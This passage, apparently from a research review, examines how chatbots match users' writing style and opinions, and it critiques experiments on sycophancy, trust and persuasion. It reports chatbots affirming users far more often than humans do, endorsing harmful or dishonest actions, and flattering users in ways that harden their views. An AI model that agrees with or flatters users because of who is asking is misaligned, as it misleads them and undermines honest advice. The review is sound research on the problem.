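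Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. That seems right to me, because a model has no way to recognize the occasional case where a reliable textbook is wrong or a user with no argument is right. So accuracy alone can't distinguish warranted agreement from sycophancy. It is still useful to count corrections separately from changes for the worse, as *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does.

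How often a model switches answers also depends on how sure it was of its first one. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice question dozens of times and then suggested a different answer. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched in 20% of cases overall, in 14% when it had given the same answer every time, and in 30% when its answers had varied. Guo and colleagues call only the 14% pure sycophancy. This may undercount sycophancy, because an unsure model still has little reason to adopt a suggestion that comes without an argument. Still, the results show that two models with the same switching rate could differ in how sycophantic they are.

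A good test of opinion matching therefore also needs to change the evidence while keeping the user's view the same. The model's answer should barely change when only the user's view changes, but it should change when someone gives the model a good argument.

### Changing style and view separately

To separate style matching from opinion matching, researchers can combine these methods in a factorial test, which varies a request's style and opinion independently. They write the request in four versions (casual or formal, for or against a position) with the same facts in each. They then score each reply for both its style and the position it takes.

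| | Reply's style moves toward the user's | Reply's position moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the user's style changes** | Style matching | Leakage from style into opinion |
| **Only the user's view changes** | Leakage from opinion into style | Opinion matching |

In the right-hand column, opinion matching means that the chatbot's position moves toward the user's view. A chatbot that matches only style would shift only in the top left cell, and one that matches only opinion would shift only in the bottom right. With leakage from opinion into style, a chatbot might write casually to users it agrees with and turn formal when it disagrees.

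Leakage from style into opinion can take two forms. A chatbot might guess from a casual style that the user favours closing the high street, and so endorse closure more often for casual users, whatever view they state. Or it might agree more with casual users, whichever view they state. The invented figures below illustrate the second form by showing how often a chatbot endorses closure.

| | User favours closure | User opposes closure | Difference |
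|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal user** | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| **Casual user** | 85% | 35% | 50 points |

The chatbot matches casual users' opinions five times as strongly, but a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that style had no effect on opinion, because the average is 60% in both rows. To detect the effect, the researcher has to run the reversal test within each style and compare the differences.

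It is hard to change a message's style without changing anything else. Rewriting the flu message in formal prose would remove its anger and probably some of its certainty, and Bhalla and Gligorić's result suggests that the loss of certainty would matter. Independent readers could check that both versions sound equally sure. Li, Menon and colleagues avoided this problem when they varied users' moods, which did affect the models' verdicts. They left the post unchanged and described the mood separately, in an earlier message or in background instructions to the model. This keeps the opinion's wording identical, but it tests the effect of a stated mood rather than one expressed through writing style.

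A model can evidently change its tone a lot without changing its claims. Balani and Panda crossed four kinds of instruction with four sets of statistical results, collected 480 reports from a language model, and scored tone and substance separately. When the data contained a misleading pattern that a further check had exposed, instructions to be brutally sceptical changed only the tone in 83% of reports and never changed the conclusion. The instructions told the model how to approach the data, so the experiment didn't test whether the model copied a user's style.

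When the data contained a genuine effect, a language model judging reports written under the same instructions marked 97% as having a changed conclusion and 100% as having only a change in tone. A report can't have both, since a "tone-only" change required the conclusion to stay essentially correct. The judge seems to have marked any harsh report as a change in tone. One remedy would be to reduce each reply to a plain statement of its conclusion and show only that statement to the judge scoring opinion.

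## Whether users notice a chatbot matching their style

A chatbot can match a user's function words without the user noticing, since hardly anyone tracks how often other people say "the" or "of". Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested whether this kind of matching makes a chatbot seem more personal. Users rated a chatbot with a fixed style as more adaptive than one that kept adjusting its style to match their own.

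The 162 participants, all US adults, each chatted for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot running on OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano model. For about half of them, the chatbot had one fixed instruction, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". Before each reply to the others, software counted the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the counts into an extra instruction in plain English. For example, if the user had been writing informally, the instruction might be to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone. Participants did not know which version they had.

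Afterwards, users rated their agreement that the chatbot's language style "seemed to adapt to the way I was talking", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The fixed style averaged 4.14 and the adaptive one 3.74. Users of the fixed style were also more satisfied and found the chatbot more personalised and more humanlike. Differences in trust, rapport, engagement and the sense of someone being present were not statistically significant.

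The result for adaptiveness is fairly strong, but the result for satisfaction is weaker. Brandt and Wang tested seven main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. They corrected for this in a side analysis of what people talked about, but not in their main results on style. The same correction would raise the p-value for satisfaction from 0.009 to 0.063, and none of the seven outcomes would then be below the usual cut-off of 0.05. So the experiment gives good reason to think that the adaptation didn't impress users, but weaker reason to think that it put them off.

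### How different the two chatbots were

The two versions did not differ significantly in average LSM score, only in how the score changed over the conversation. The fixed chatbot became less similar to its user, while the adaptive chatbot's similarity held steadier, and the trends differed by 0.006 per turn. Brandt and Wang take this as confirmation that the adaptation worked and describe the adaptive chatbot as objectively more adaptive.

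That is a very small difference. If a conversation lasted ten turns and both chatbots had the same average score, the fixed one would start 0.027 ahead and finish 0.027 behind. With a user whose words are 12% pronouns, 0.027 is about the difference between a chatbot that uses 9% pronouns and one that uses 8.5%. Nobody would notice a difference of one pronoun in every 200 words. If the averages were equal, the fixed chatbot would also have matched users slightly more closely at the start, when they were forming their first impressions.

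Similarity scores also normally fall during human conversation. Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2017), in *Linguistic style accommodation shapes impression formation and rapport in computer-mediated communication*, measured function words turn by turn while pairs of students chatted by instant message, and found that similarity fell by 0.006 with each turn.

The fixed chatbot was probably adapting too. Its instruction stayed the same, but its replies could still change with the user's messages, as GPT-4o's did in *Who Accommodates Whom?*. Brandt and Wang may therefore have compared a model that adapted without being told to with the same model given extra instructions on how to adapt.

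The average user of the fixed chatbot agreed that its style had adapted to them, with a score of 4.14, and may have been right. But users might have said the same of any chatbot that answered them sensibly. Each tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

### Unstable style or weaker answers

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive chatbot's manner kept shifting and that users took this for incoherence. People expect a companion to have a stable character, and one that is chatty in one message and formal in the next may seem to be playing a role badly. The software translated counts into labels such as "casual", so a small change in a user's pronouns might have switched the label and altered the whole reply. But it also pooled the user's last five messages, which should have smoothed out much of the variation.

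There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Brandt and Wang asked users in the survey whether the chatbot had "used a consistent language style throughout the conversation", which is the obvious test, and invited comments on how it communicated. They report no results from either question. They also don't report how much each chatbot's style varied from one reply to the next. They acknowledge that the explanation is exploratory and that testing it would require manipulating stability directly.

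Another possibility is that users judge adaptiveness by whether the chatbot responds to what they said. If a user mentions a sick dog and the chatbot asks about it two messages later, the user will probably feel that the chatbot has adapted to them, regardless of how it uses pronouns. This feeling would affect answers to several survey questions. Participants rated whether the chatbot seemed to understand their preferences on the personalisation scale, and whether it was helpful on the satisfaction scale. Even their answers about language style could have reflected a general impression of being listened to.

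If so, the adaptive chatbot may have scored lower because its answers were worse. A small model given a new instruction about tone before every reply might well write blander replies, with less about the user's dog. The instructions may also have clashed. The software put each one in front of the chatbot's main prompt, and if that prompt still specified moderate formality, a casual user's chatbot received instructions to be both casual and moderately formal. It is hard to tell whether either problem occurred, because Brandt and Wang leave the details of the prompting out of their paper.

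The comparison also depended on which fixed style the researchers chose. A friendly, moderately formal style may suit most people for a ten-minute chat with a stranger. The same adaptive chatbot could have beaten one with a curt fixed style.

A useful control would be a chatbot that adapts, turn by turn, to another participant's messages. It would get the same kind of changing instructions without matching its own user. If people rated it as low as the adaptive chatbot, the matching itself would not explain the low ratings. To separate unstable style from weak content, researchers could have the model draft every reply under the fixed instruction and then restyle the draft, checking that the content stayed the same. Until someone does this, weak content seems at least as good an explanation as incoherence, because it assumes only that users noticed what people ordinarily notice in a conversation.

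The experiment also varied the chatbot's picture. Some participants had no picture, some picked an animal from a gallery, and some described a character for an image generator to draw. Those who created a picture reported more rapport than those who picked one (3.96 versus 3.53). Brandt and Wang conclude that giving users visible control works better than covert mimicry. But people who created a picture did not report significantly more rapport than people who had none, so picking from the gallery may have lowered rapport rather than creating a picture having raised it. Nobody in the experiment controlled the chatbot's style, so whether users would like style matching they had asked for is still an open question.

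### Measured and felt matching between people

People don't seem to feel function-word matching in human conversation either. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker's *Linguistic style matching in social interaction* (2002) introduced the measure behind LSM. As Muir and colleagues describe its findings, pairs who chatted online matched each other's style, but the degree of matching was unrelated to the rapport they reported. McMahon (2026) likewise notes in *Why Are You Arguing With Me?*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, that three experiments in the 2002 work found no significant correlation between matching and how well people rated the interaction. Researchers, including Brandt and Wang, nevertheless often cite the 2002 paper as evidence that matching goes with rapport.

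Pennebaker came to think that matching reflects engagement rather than liking. According to Discover's *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, the idea came from a radio play in which a couple broke up in almost identical language. He and a colleague then analysed the Watergate tapes of President Nixon's conversations and found about as much matching in intensely hostile exchanges as in intensely friendly ones. This would explain why LSM predicts rapport so poorly. People shouting at each other are paying close attention, and a rude reply to the flu message could score as high as a sympathetic one.

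Outside observers do somewhat better with voice and movement, though not reliably. *Behavioral and Judged Coordination in Adult Informal Social Interactions* used sixteen one-minute clips of conversation, eight with high measured coordination between the partners and eight with low. In the first study, 51 people rated the clips and could tell high from low coordination when two men were talking, but not when two women were. Their task was also easier than a chatbot user's, because the clips came from the two ends of the scale and the judges could see and hear the speakers and only had to look for coordination. A user is busy with the conversation and usually has only text.

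Even where matching goes with liking, adjusting to the other person's style may not be what causes the liking. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* points out that two people can score as well matched because they were similar before they met. Perhaps they get on because they share a background or way of thinking, which also shows in their function words. If so, a chatbot that copied a user's function words would be copying only a by-product of the similarity that makes people get on.

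### Trust, effort and persuasion

Experiments with artificial partners can avoid this problem because researchers decide which users are matched. Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, built a voice agent that separated style from content more than Brandt and Wang's chatbot did. Its language model generated ten replies, which usually meant much the same thing, and the software favoured those closest to the user in pronoun use, repetition and length. The agent also adjusted its pitch, loudness and speed to follow changes in the user's.

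Thirty people talked for about 18 minutes, half with this agent and half with a version that did no matching. They covered everyday subjects such as films and a trip to London. The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the agent or their rating of the interaction.

Among "high consideration" speakers, who pause more and speak with less force, the average trust rating was 4.56 for the matching agent and 3.6 for the one that didn't match. "High involvement" speakers, who talk faster and louder and often overlap with their partner, trusted both about equally. Hoegen and colleagues had predicted that considerate speakers would care more about matching, which counts in favour of the result. But it rests on fourteen people, only five of whom had the version without matching, and the difference between the two groups' responses to matching did not reach statistical significance.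 In their introduction, the researchers nevertheless write that matching increased users' trust, without restricting this to one group.

Other studies found clearer benefits. Hoegen and colleagues describe two of them. In one, by Shamekhi and colleagues (2016), people liked whichever agent had a conversational style like their own. In the other, by Levitan and colleagues (2016), people found an avatar more reliable and likeable when it adjusted its voice to the speaker's. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) mentions that multilingual users preferred a chatbot that mixed languages as they did. Users can hear how fast a voice is talking, and can hardly miss which language a reply is in. Matching may need to be about this noticeable before people like a chatbot for it. Mixing languages could also make the replies easier to read,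 so users might prefer them even if they didn't care about similarity.

Ease of understanding is probably the best-supported benefit of matching in text. McMahon cites an experiment by Spillner and Wenig (2021) in which users were less frustrated and found the task less work with a chatbot that aligned its language with theirs. But Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that when a negotiation chatbot reused its users' vocabulary, this had no significant effect on their satisfaction or on how trustworthy they found it.

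McMahon's own small experiment suggests the same. Twenty people each held six short debates with GPT-4o-mini on questions such as whether 21 should be the legal driving age worldwide. The model was instructed to match the participant's language in three debates and to differ from it in the other three. It always argued against the participant's position, so it matched style without matching opinion. Participants found the matching agent's arguments easier to understand (4.00 against 3.16 on a five-point scale) and its debates less mentally demanding (2.11 against 2.74).

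Neither trust nor persuasion differed significantly between the two agents. On a 100-point scale of agreement, participants moved an average of 5.7 points toward the matching agent's position and 7.2 points toward the other agent's. Some moved a long way toward the agent that didn't match them, while others moved away from it. With only twenty participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

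Participants also did not rate the matching agent as significantly more similar to them in how it communicated (2.95 versus 2.42 on average), even though the other agent was designed to sound different from them. The agents' function-word scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.52, but the matching agent reused about twice as much of the participants' vocabulary. The other agent could take the role of an analyst or a policy adviser to sound unlike the user, so its jargon may have caused some of the extra mental effort. A chatbot with a plain style of its own might have been just as easy to follow as the matching agent.

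### When matching helps and when it backfires

A user can benefit from style matching without noticing it. If a user writes "meds" and the chatbot writes "pharmacotherapy", the user has to work out that they mean the same thing. A chatbot that also writes "meds" saves that effort, and the user may find the reply clear without noticing the match. This fits Thakerar and colleagues' proposal that people adapt their speech to resemble the other person's partly to make themselves easier to understand.

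Repeating someone's words can also show that they were heard correctly. McMahon describes a study by van Baaren and colleagues (2003) in which waitresses received bigger tips when they repeated customers' orders exactly than when they paraphrased them. Customers who heard their exact words also learned that their order was correct, though psychologists usually treat the bigger tips as a benefit of mimicry. A chatbot that repeats the user's phrase for a problem may get credit for the same reason. Copying how often the user says "the" would reassure the user much less, because function words carry little of this information.

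Whether matching produces rapport also depends on the relationship. Muir and colleagues had students discuss business ideas by instant message for five minutes at a time. In some pairs, a "worker" pitched the idea and a "judge" could award extra money for it. In other pairs, the students had equal standing. The researchers measured how far each student moved from their own usual function-word rates toward their partner's.

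Between equals, people reported more rapport with partners whose style had moved toward theirs. The judges' ratings did not depend on how much the workers matched them. But workers reported less rapport with judges who matched them more, and a second study found the same, with a borderline result. Muir and colleagues suggest that a judge who talks like a worker seems patronising or hard to predict because people don't expect it of the role. Since the researchers did not control the matching, something else in those judges' messages could have put the workers off. Results are also mixed for matching by people in the weaker position. In face-to-face conversations, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2016) found that matching by the lower-power speaker was associated with more rapport.

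It is unclear which of these roles a chatbot has. It takes instructions like a subordinate, but someone who asks it about flu medicine may treat it as an authority. If the results apply to chatbots, users could like a casual manner in a chat about films but dislike it in medical advice. Brandt and Wang's companion chatbot was presumably closest to an equal, where matching should have helped most, yet it brought no measurable gain. However, their adaptation hardly changed how closely the chatbot matched users on average, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

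Matching is riskier when the mood is bad. McMahon cites research by Bowen and colleagues (2017), who found that closer matching between couples was associated with less positive emotion when they discussed a problem in their relationship, but more when they discussed a problem that only one of them had. Hoegen and colleagues summarise work on text chat by Scissors and colleagues, in which pairs with high trust repeated more of each other's words, but similarity in negative words was associated with lower trust.

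Hoegen and colleagues also warn that automatic matching could create a loop. A poor answer frustrates the user, the frustration changes how the user talks, and the agent copies the change, which makes the conversation worse. They did not test this, but the risk is clear in a system that copies tone regardless of its cause. The user with the flu is angry at a doctor, so an exasperated "ugh" from the chatbot sounds like sympathy. If the user were angry at the chatbot for a wrong answer, the same "ugh" would sound like irritation with the user.

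## Experiments that vary tone and opinion separately

When people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, whether it takes their side affects how they see the quarrel afterwards. Its tone seems to matter much less. Cheng and colleagues tested the two separately in an experiment with 804 people, part of the work on social sycophancy they published in *Science* in March 2026.

Each participant read one of four posts from the Reddit forum, imagined having written it, and then read a single reply. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the posters. The affirming replies were GPT-4o's own, as Cheng and colleagues explain in an earlier preprint. For the critical replies, they had GPT-4o make a Reddit commenter's argument in GPT-4o's usual style. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to keep the content but sound more casual and intimate, like a close friend, with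 phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". Each post therefore had four possible replies, with affirming and critical content each written in a friendly and a machine-like style.

Participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined these three answers into a score for willingness to repair the relationship.

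People who read an affirming reply rated themselves about 62% more in the right (about two points) than people who read a critical one, and were about 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The friendly style did not significantly affect either score, and it did not significantly change the effect of the affirming replies. In the messages, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

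The experiment could have missed an effect of style of two or three tenths of a point, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the effect of affirmation. The estimated effect of affirmation on feeling right was 2.07 points, give or take 0.32, and the margin for style should be similar if the four groups were about equal in size.

### What the affirming replies were compared with

The 62% and 28% come from replies that told people they were right and replies that told them they were wrong, so they don't measure how far affirmation moves people from the view they would have held without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Some, perhaps most, of the gap between the two figures could come from the critical replies making people more contrite.

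The same problem affects a later experiment, in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the others to one instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Each chatbot's position was set before the conversation began, regardless of what the user had done. People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

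These effects are smaller than those for the imagined quarrels. That makes sense, because people know their own quarrels well and have usually formed a view already, while someone imagining a stranger's quarrel has only the post and the reply to go on. The live chats did not vary style, so the finding that style made no difference to people's conclusions comes only from single replies about other people's problems. A friendly tone might matter more over eight rounds of chat about one's own life.

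The affirming chatbot in the live chats was no caricature. Cheng and colleagues checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, using the action endorsement rate, which they calculate like this:

action endorsement rate = replies that explicitly endorse the action / (replies that explicitly endorse it + replies that explicitly do not)

On general requests for advice, human answers affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the eleven models averaged 48 percentage points more, or about 87%. The paper's summary says that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but a chart in The Decoder shows that the gaps are in percentage points, so the models' rate on these questions was more than double the human rate. Even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human rate. On statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as pretending to have sent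 documents earlier, the models averaged 47%.

The rate leaves out every reply that takes no explicit position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice counted toward it. A model with a rate of 87% therefore endorsed 87% of the actions it openly judged, but it may have openly judged fewer than a third of the actions users described. Cheng and colleagues left out the other replies because human raters could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. They found the same broad pattern when they included those replies in various ways.

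Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, studied conversations about politics. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. It affirmed one group's views on gun control and questioned another's. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o with no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

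Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Both effects were small. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found less even effects. 59% of participants changed their opinion to some degree after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 33% after one that reinforced their view and 31% after one that gave a balanced account. People who already hold a view may have less room to move toward it than away from it. If the same is true of quarrels, the critical replies probably account for much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

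*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a sycophantic chatbot could bring people with opposite inclinations closer together. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

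The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one. A version instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but it did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chat did. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

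This is probably because an adviser who leans toward the user's side can still mention things the user hadn't considered. In the decisions with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot made people more accurate. A chatbot can list the considerations that bear on an investment, but it has less information to draw on in a personal quarrel, which it knows about only from one of the people involved. The results therefore don't show that affirmation is harmless in the cases that Cheng and colleagues studied. But they do make it risky to infer, from a comparison of chatbots that agree with chatbots that disagree, that ordinary chatbots make people more stubborn than no chatbot would.

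### When compliments and agreement come together

A chatbot's tone may affect what people think of it, and the effect seems to depend on whether the chatbot agrees with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes on average. Every version of the chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. The adaptive version then gave only arguments on the user's side, while the consistent version kept giving both sides. Each version was either complimentary, with a warm tone and frequent praise, or neutral and professional.

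Afterwards, people rated the chatbot's authenticity from 1 to 7. They judged whether its replies felt artificial, its messages seemed insincere and it was pretending to please them. Higher scores meant they saw less of these traits.

| Chatbot | Authenticity | Users who kept or strengthened their initial view |
|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary, takes the user's side** | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| **Complimentary, gives both sides** | 4.03 | 60.4% |
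| **Neutral, takes the user's side** | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| **Neutral, gives both sides** | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Taking the user's side made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also paid compliments, but more authentic when its manner was neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal at face value but start to suspect a motive when several appear together. For example, an adviser who agrees in a businesslike way may seem persuaded, but also calling the user thoughtful and wise may make the adviser seem to want something.

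The effect is small, since the combination of manner and stance explained about 2% of the variation in authenticity, and all four averages are close to the middle of the scale. Sun and Wang describe the difference between 3.55 and 4.03 as significant, but their standard errors suggest that a difference would need to be about 0.56 to be significant by itself. The evidence is better for the reversal between the two manners than for the difference within either manner. Their conclusion about trust is also indirect, because they estimated how far authenticity could account for differences in trust using answers that people gave in the same survey.

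The complimentary manner also included agreement, since its instructions suggested phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and "You're absolutely right!" A complimentary chatbot that was supposed to give both sides could tell a sceptic that they were absolutely right and then explain the benefits of self-driving cars. One that took the user's side agreed in both its phrasing and its arguments. People may therefore have found it insincere because it agreed too much, regardless of how warm it was. Sun and Wang acknowledge that the neutral chatbot was more formal as well as less flattering, so formality could also have contributed.

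It's unclear how strongly people noticed the difference in manner. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but it looks too small to be significant given the standard errors they report. In a pretest, the difference was 0.7. The manner did have some effect in the main experiment, since people had a stronger sense of social presence with the complimentary chatbot (4.10 against 3.56).

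Cheng and colleagues found something similar in the one result where style mattered. They measured moral trust, which covers whether the adviser seems truthful, considerate and genuine, on a scale from 0 to 7. On the usual reading of their coefficients, affirming someone raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded like a machine, and by almost nothing when it sounded like a friend. The preprint's figures also imply that a friendly style raised moral trust in critical replies by about 0.4 points, which may be because people prefer to hear criticism of their behavior delivered kindly.

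This result is fragile too. The interaction was −0.57, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The preprint instead reported −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for people's willingness to use the chatbot again, and the latter effect is no longer significant in the published version. But the direction is the same as in Sun and Wang's experiment, which used replies from different chatbots and different topics and questions. In both experiments, agreement improved people's view of the chatbot more when its manner was plain.

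### Facts, validation and flattery

Sun and Wang also measured attitudes to self-driving cars before and after the chat and found no significant overall change. That test could easily have missed an effect of agreement, because agreement could make supporters more favourable and sceptics less so, leaving the average unchanged.

The last column of the table above is more relevant, because it counts people whose attitude stayed the same or moved further in its original direction. Averaged across the two manners, this group included about 70% of people whose chatbot took their side and 59% of those who heard both sides. Averaged across the two stances, it included 64% of people with a complimentary chatbot and 65% of those with a neutral one. It looks as if content had an effect and manner didn't. But Sun and Wang give no significance test for these percentages, and they count people who didn't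 move as reinforced. The average change was also slightly larger with the chatbots that gave both sides, which is hard to reconcile with those chatbots reinforcing people less.

Rathje and colleagues give better evidence on what changes people's minds. Their second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended the work to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, they separated telling users that their view is reasonable from giving them facts that support it. An agreeable chatbot usually does both together.

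*Sycophantic Chatbots Inflate People's Perceptions That They Are "Better Than Average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some chatbots were sycophantic and others disagreeable. Some of each kind supplied facts, while the rest only validated or challenged the user. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic ones ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable ones. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended on validation.

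For example, a chatbot could tell someone who wants stricter gun laws that their view is understandable and that many thoughtful people share it, or it could list only the studies that favour stricter laws. These results suggest that the person would enjoy the reassurance, but that the one-sided list would do more to harden their opinion. However, finding a significant difference between the fact-giving chatbots and none between the others is only suggestive. Being confident that facts made the difference would require comparing those two differences directly.

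The experiment separates two parts of opinion matching, endorsing a view and supplying evidence for it, and suggests that evidence has more effect on attitudes. It does not compare opinion with tone, because a chatbot that validates a political view without giving facts is still agreeing with it, which counts as opinion matching in this report.

The large effect of affirmation in the quarrels need not conflict with this result, because the replies there contained reasons as well as a verdict. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which resembles leaving out the facts on one side. People also post on the Reddit forum for an outsider's judgement, so a verdict may change their view even without reasons. By contrast, someone with a settled opinion on abortion has little reason to change it because a chatbot shares it.

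*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) provides evidence that flattery can affect opinions too. Participants learned about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, from a chatbot that gave information slanted for or against the system. The chatbot's tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller but also significant effect.

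The tone's effect on opinions was the same whether the information favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, so it is unlikely that flattery simply made people more willing to believe what they read. If it had, flattered people would have become more favourable to ranked-choice voting after reading information for it and less favourable after reading information against it. Perhaps a pleasant conversation made people feel better about its subject.

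The choice of topic probably made both effects larger, since many people know little about ranked-choice voting and the effects were weaker among those who had come across it before. Tone may have more influence when people have little information and no opinion to defend. The experiment varied the chatbot's slant independently of what the user believed, so it didn't directly test opinion matching.

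Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for a possible benefit of flattery, that it makes people readier to accept criticism, and found no evidence of it. Changes in people's decisions followed the content of the conversation. People with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot gave a greater share of opposing arguments and when it stated more facts. This part of their evidence is less decisive than an experiment on tone alone would be, because the more sycophantic of their two chatbots both flattered more and gave more one-sided arguments.

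### Judging the chatbot and judging the question

A simple reading of these results is that tone affects how people judge the chatbot and content affects what they conclude about the question. The evidence supports the part about conclusions fairly well. In the experiment on quarrels, content had a large effect on people's conclusions and style had no detectable effect. In the political chats, facts seemed to matter more than validation. Ranked-choice voting is an exception because tone also had an effect, though a weaker one than the information.

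The content of a chatbot's replies also affects how people judge the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. These differences were larger and more consistent than any they found for style. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people were less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when the chatbot took their side (2.09 against 2.75). The chatbot's manner had no significant effect on this score.

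More agreement doesn't always make a chatbot more popular. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the other findings because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, and Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreement to challenge. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already favoured the user's side with one that favoured it even more. People may like an adviser who is on their side but lose patience with one who offers only agreement.

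Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the distinction between judging the adviser and judging the question, although it didn't vary tone. They showed 801 people the machine-like replies, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People placed more trust, especially moral trust, in the supposed human and rated the reply as better. But affirmation changed their view of the quarrel about as much in both cases, so people can evidently think less of a source and still accept its conclusion.

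What people think of a chatbot could still affect their opinions in the long run. If someone comes back every day because the chatbot has a pleasant manner, they will hear many more of its verdicts, and each verdict can have an effect even if the tone adds nothing. A company could then increase its chatbot's influence by improving only the chatbot's manner. None of these experiments could detect this, because each measured people's opinions after a single session.

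### Warmth is not the user's own style

These experiments changed how friendly, flattering or formal the chatbot was, but none matched its style to the individual user. In the experiment on imagined quarrels, participants hadn't written the post, so the reply had no writing of theirs to match. Sun and Wang's participants wrote their own messages, but the complimentary chatbot was meant to be warm with everyone.

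*Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (2019) and *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants* (2019) compared assistants that matched the user's way of talking with assistants that didn't, but did not vary the assistants' opinions. McMahon's debating chatbot always argued against the participant, so there was no comparison with a chatbot that agreed. No experiment appears to have varied both whether a chatbot matches the user's own style and whether it matches the user's opinion.

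Such an experiment could be based on the four flu replies. Researchers would recruit people who normally write casually and people who normally write formally, ask them to describe a similar complaint in their own words, and give each person one of the four replies. The casual no would match the casual writers' style but not the formal writers'. If it persuaded casual writers more than formal ones, beyond any general difference in how easily the two groups change their minds, the match would be a better explanation than casualness alone. The researchers would write the content of the yes and the no first, then vary only the wording, so that the casual yes expressed no more agreement than the formal one. Another group would get no reply, to show what people conclude on their own.

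The participants would then rate the chatbot and say whether they still thought the doctor should have prescribed antibiotics. If matching works like friendliness did in the quarrels, a yes would mislead people about equally whether it was casual or formal, and a no would correct them about equally in either style. But matching may work differently, because McMahon's participants found a matching chatbot's arguments easier to understand, and a clearer argument could be more convincing whether its medical facts are right or wrong.

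## Whether users recognise opinion matching

A chatbot's agreement is less likely to mislead a user who can do three things. If the person with the flu gets the casual yes, they would have to notice that the chatbot agreed with them about antibiotics, realise that it agreed because of who was asking and not because of the medical evidence, and discount the agreement so that they ended up no surer than before. People seem to be good at noticing agreement, at least in other people's conversations, and much worse at the other two.

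### Noticing that a chatbot agrees

For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else. The researchers started with 30 statements about the chatbot's behaviour and kept the eight that worked best. Three cover uncritical agreement, for example whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint or questioned their assumptions. Three cover obsequiousness, meaning flattery and eagerness to please, and two cover excitement about the conversation.

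In two of the studies, readers saw a chatbot instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, and rated its sycophancy from 1 to 5. The flattering chatbot averaged 4.09 in the first study and 3.94 in the second, while the challenging one averaged 2.70 and 2.92. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the flattering chatbot would give a higher score than a random reader of the challenging one about 95% of the time in the first study and 87% in the second.

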